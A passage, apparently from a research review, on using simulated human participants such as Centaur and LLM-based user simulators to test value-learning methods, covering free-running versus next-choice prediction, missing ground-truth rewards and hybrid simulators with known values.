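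These scores come from predicting one choice at a time, after the model has seen all the person's earlier choices. A value-learning test needs the simulator to produce a whole record by itself, which is harder. Suppose someone picks the first of two options for 55 rounds and then switches to the second for 45. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice is right in 98 of the 99 rounds after the first, but it never switches when it generates the record by itself.

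Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found that Centaur has a milder form of this problem. In one task, the better of two options became the worse one halfway through. Centaur predicted choices in this task better than Llama did, but it adapted less well when it ran alone, and in some runs it never switched. A value learner that watched one of those runs might infer that Centaur liked the option itself. The choices Centaur predicted came from a simple artificial learner, so this task alone is weak evidence about people. But in a second task, with data from 31 people, Centaur predicted choices well and again behaved differently when it ran alone. People explored more when they had more rounds left to use what they learned, and Centaur didn't reproduce this.

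A model can match people's behaviour but produce it in a different way. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* points out that people can hold about three or four items in working memory, while Centaur has no comparable limit and doesn't forget. Yet on the two-choice task, its mistakes were spread across simulated participants much as people's were. An experimenter could raise the rate of forgetting in Zhu and colleagues' forgetful agents and see what the learner did. Centaur has no such setting, so if a learner fails on it, the experimenter can't easily find out which bias was responsible.

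Researchers are making simulated participants more specific. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) describes asking a simulator how, for example, a 30-year-old with strong obsessive-compulsive traits would behave on a planning task. It adds that researchers must keep checking any simulator against held-out human data.

Different checks on a simulated person can give different results, so it is not obvious which to use. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) trained language models to imitate people in online discussions and chats. Training a model to match the content of a person's real replies did not make human judges significantly more likely to mistake its replies for a person's. Training a model to pass as human did, though its replies were about as close in content to the real ones as those of the model trained to match content.

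### Realism without an answer key

A simulator like Centaur may predict people better than any hand-written agent does, but nobody specified its values. If a learner infers that Centaur values some outcome at 3, the experimenter has no correct value to compare that with, and making this comparison is the main reason to use an artificial agent.

Full access to the simulator doesn't give researchers a known reward function to check a method's results against. They can restart Centaur and put it in any situation they can describe, but by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, any reward function would still fit the behavior they observed.

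An experimenter could use the points participants earned as the answer key. This assumes that participants wanted only points, which is plausible for a short game but not for someone who was bored and wanted to finish. A simulator can also reveal some failures without an answer key. For example, if a harmless change of wording alters Centaur's choices and the learner reports a change in values, something has gone wrong.

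Some hybrids combine known values with a more realistic simulator. In *DxHF* (2025), a language model reads two texts and scores the helpfulness of each from 0 to 1. A Boltzmann rule then picks one, using a $\beta$ that the experimenter sets. The scores are recorded before the noise is added, so they can serve as the ground truth. The gap between two scores can't exceed 1, so at $\beta=1$ even a perfect text beats a useless one only 73 percent of the time. The texts and scores make the simulator more realistic, but its errors are still plain Boltzmann noise.

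Researchers can also use Centaur to improve a formula and then give the formula known values. Binz and colleagues looked at an experiment in which people chose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. A language model generated the hypothesis that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. Centaur correctly predicted some choices that this rule missed, in which people followed the most reliable expert against the majority. A weighted mixture of the two rules then fitted the data about as well as Centaur did.

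An experimenter could use that mixture as a planner and set each product's true value to the agent, which would again provide an answer key. The planner would then make mistakes that people made, at least in that experiment. But it would cover only choices between products with expert ratings, and each new kind of choice would need its own formula. The experimenter would still have to decide whether following the best expert against the majority is a mistake.
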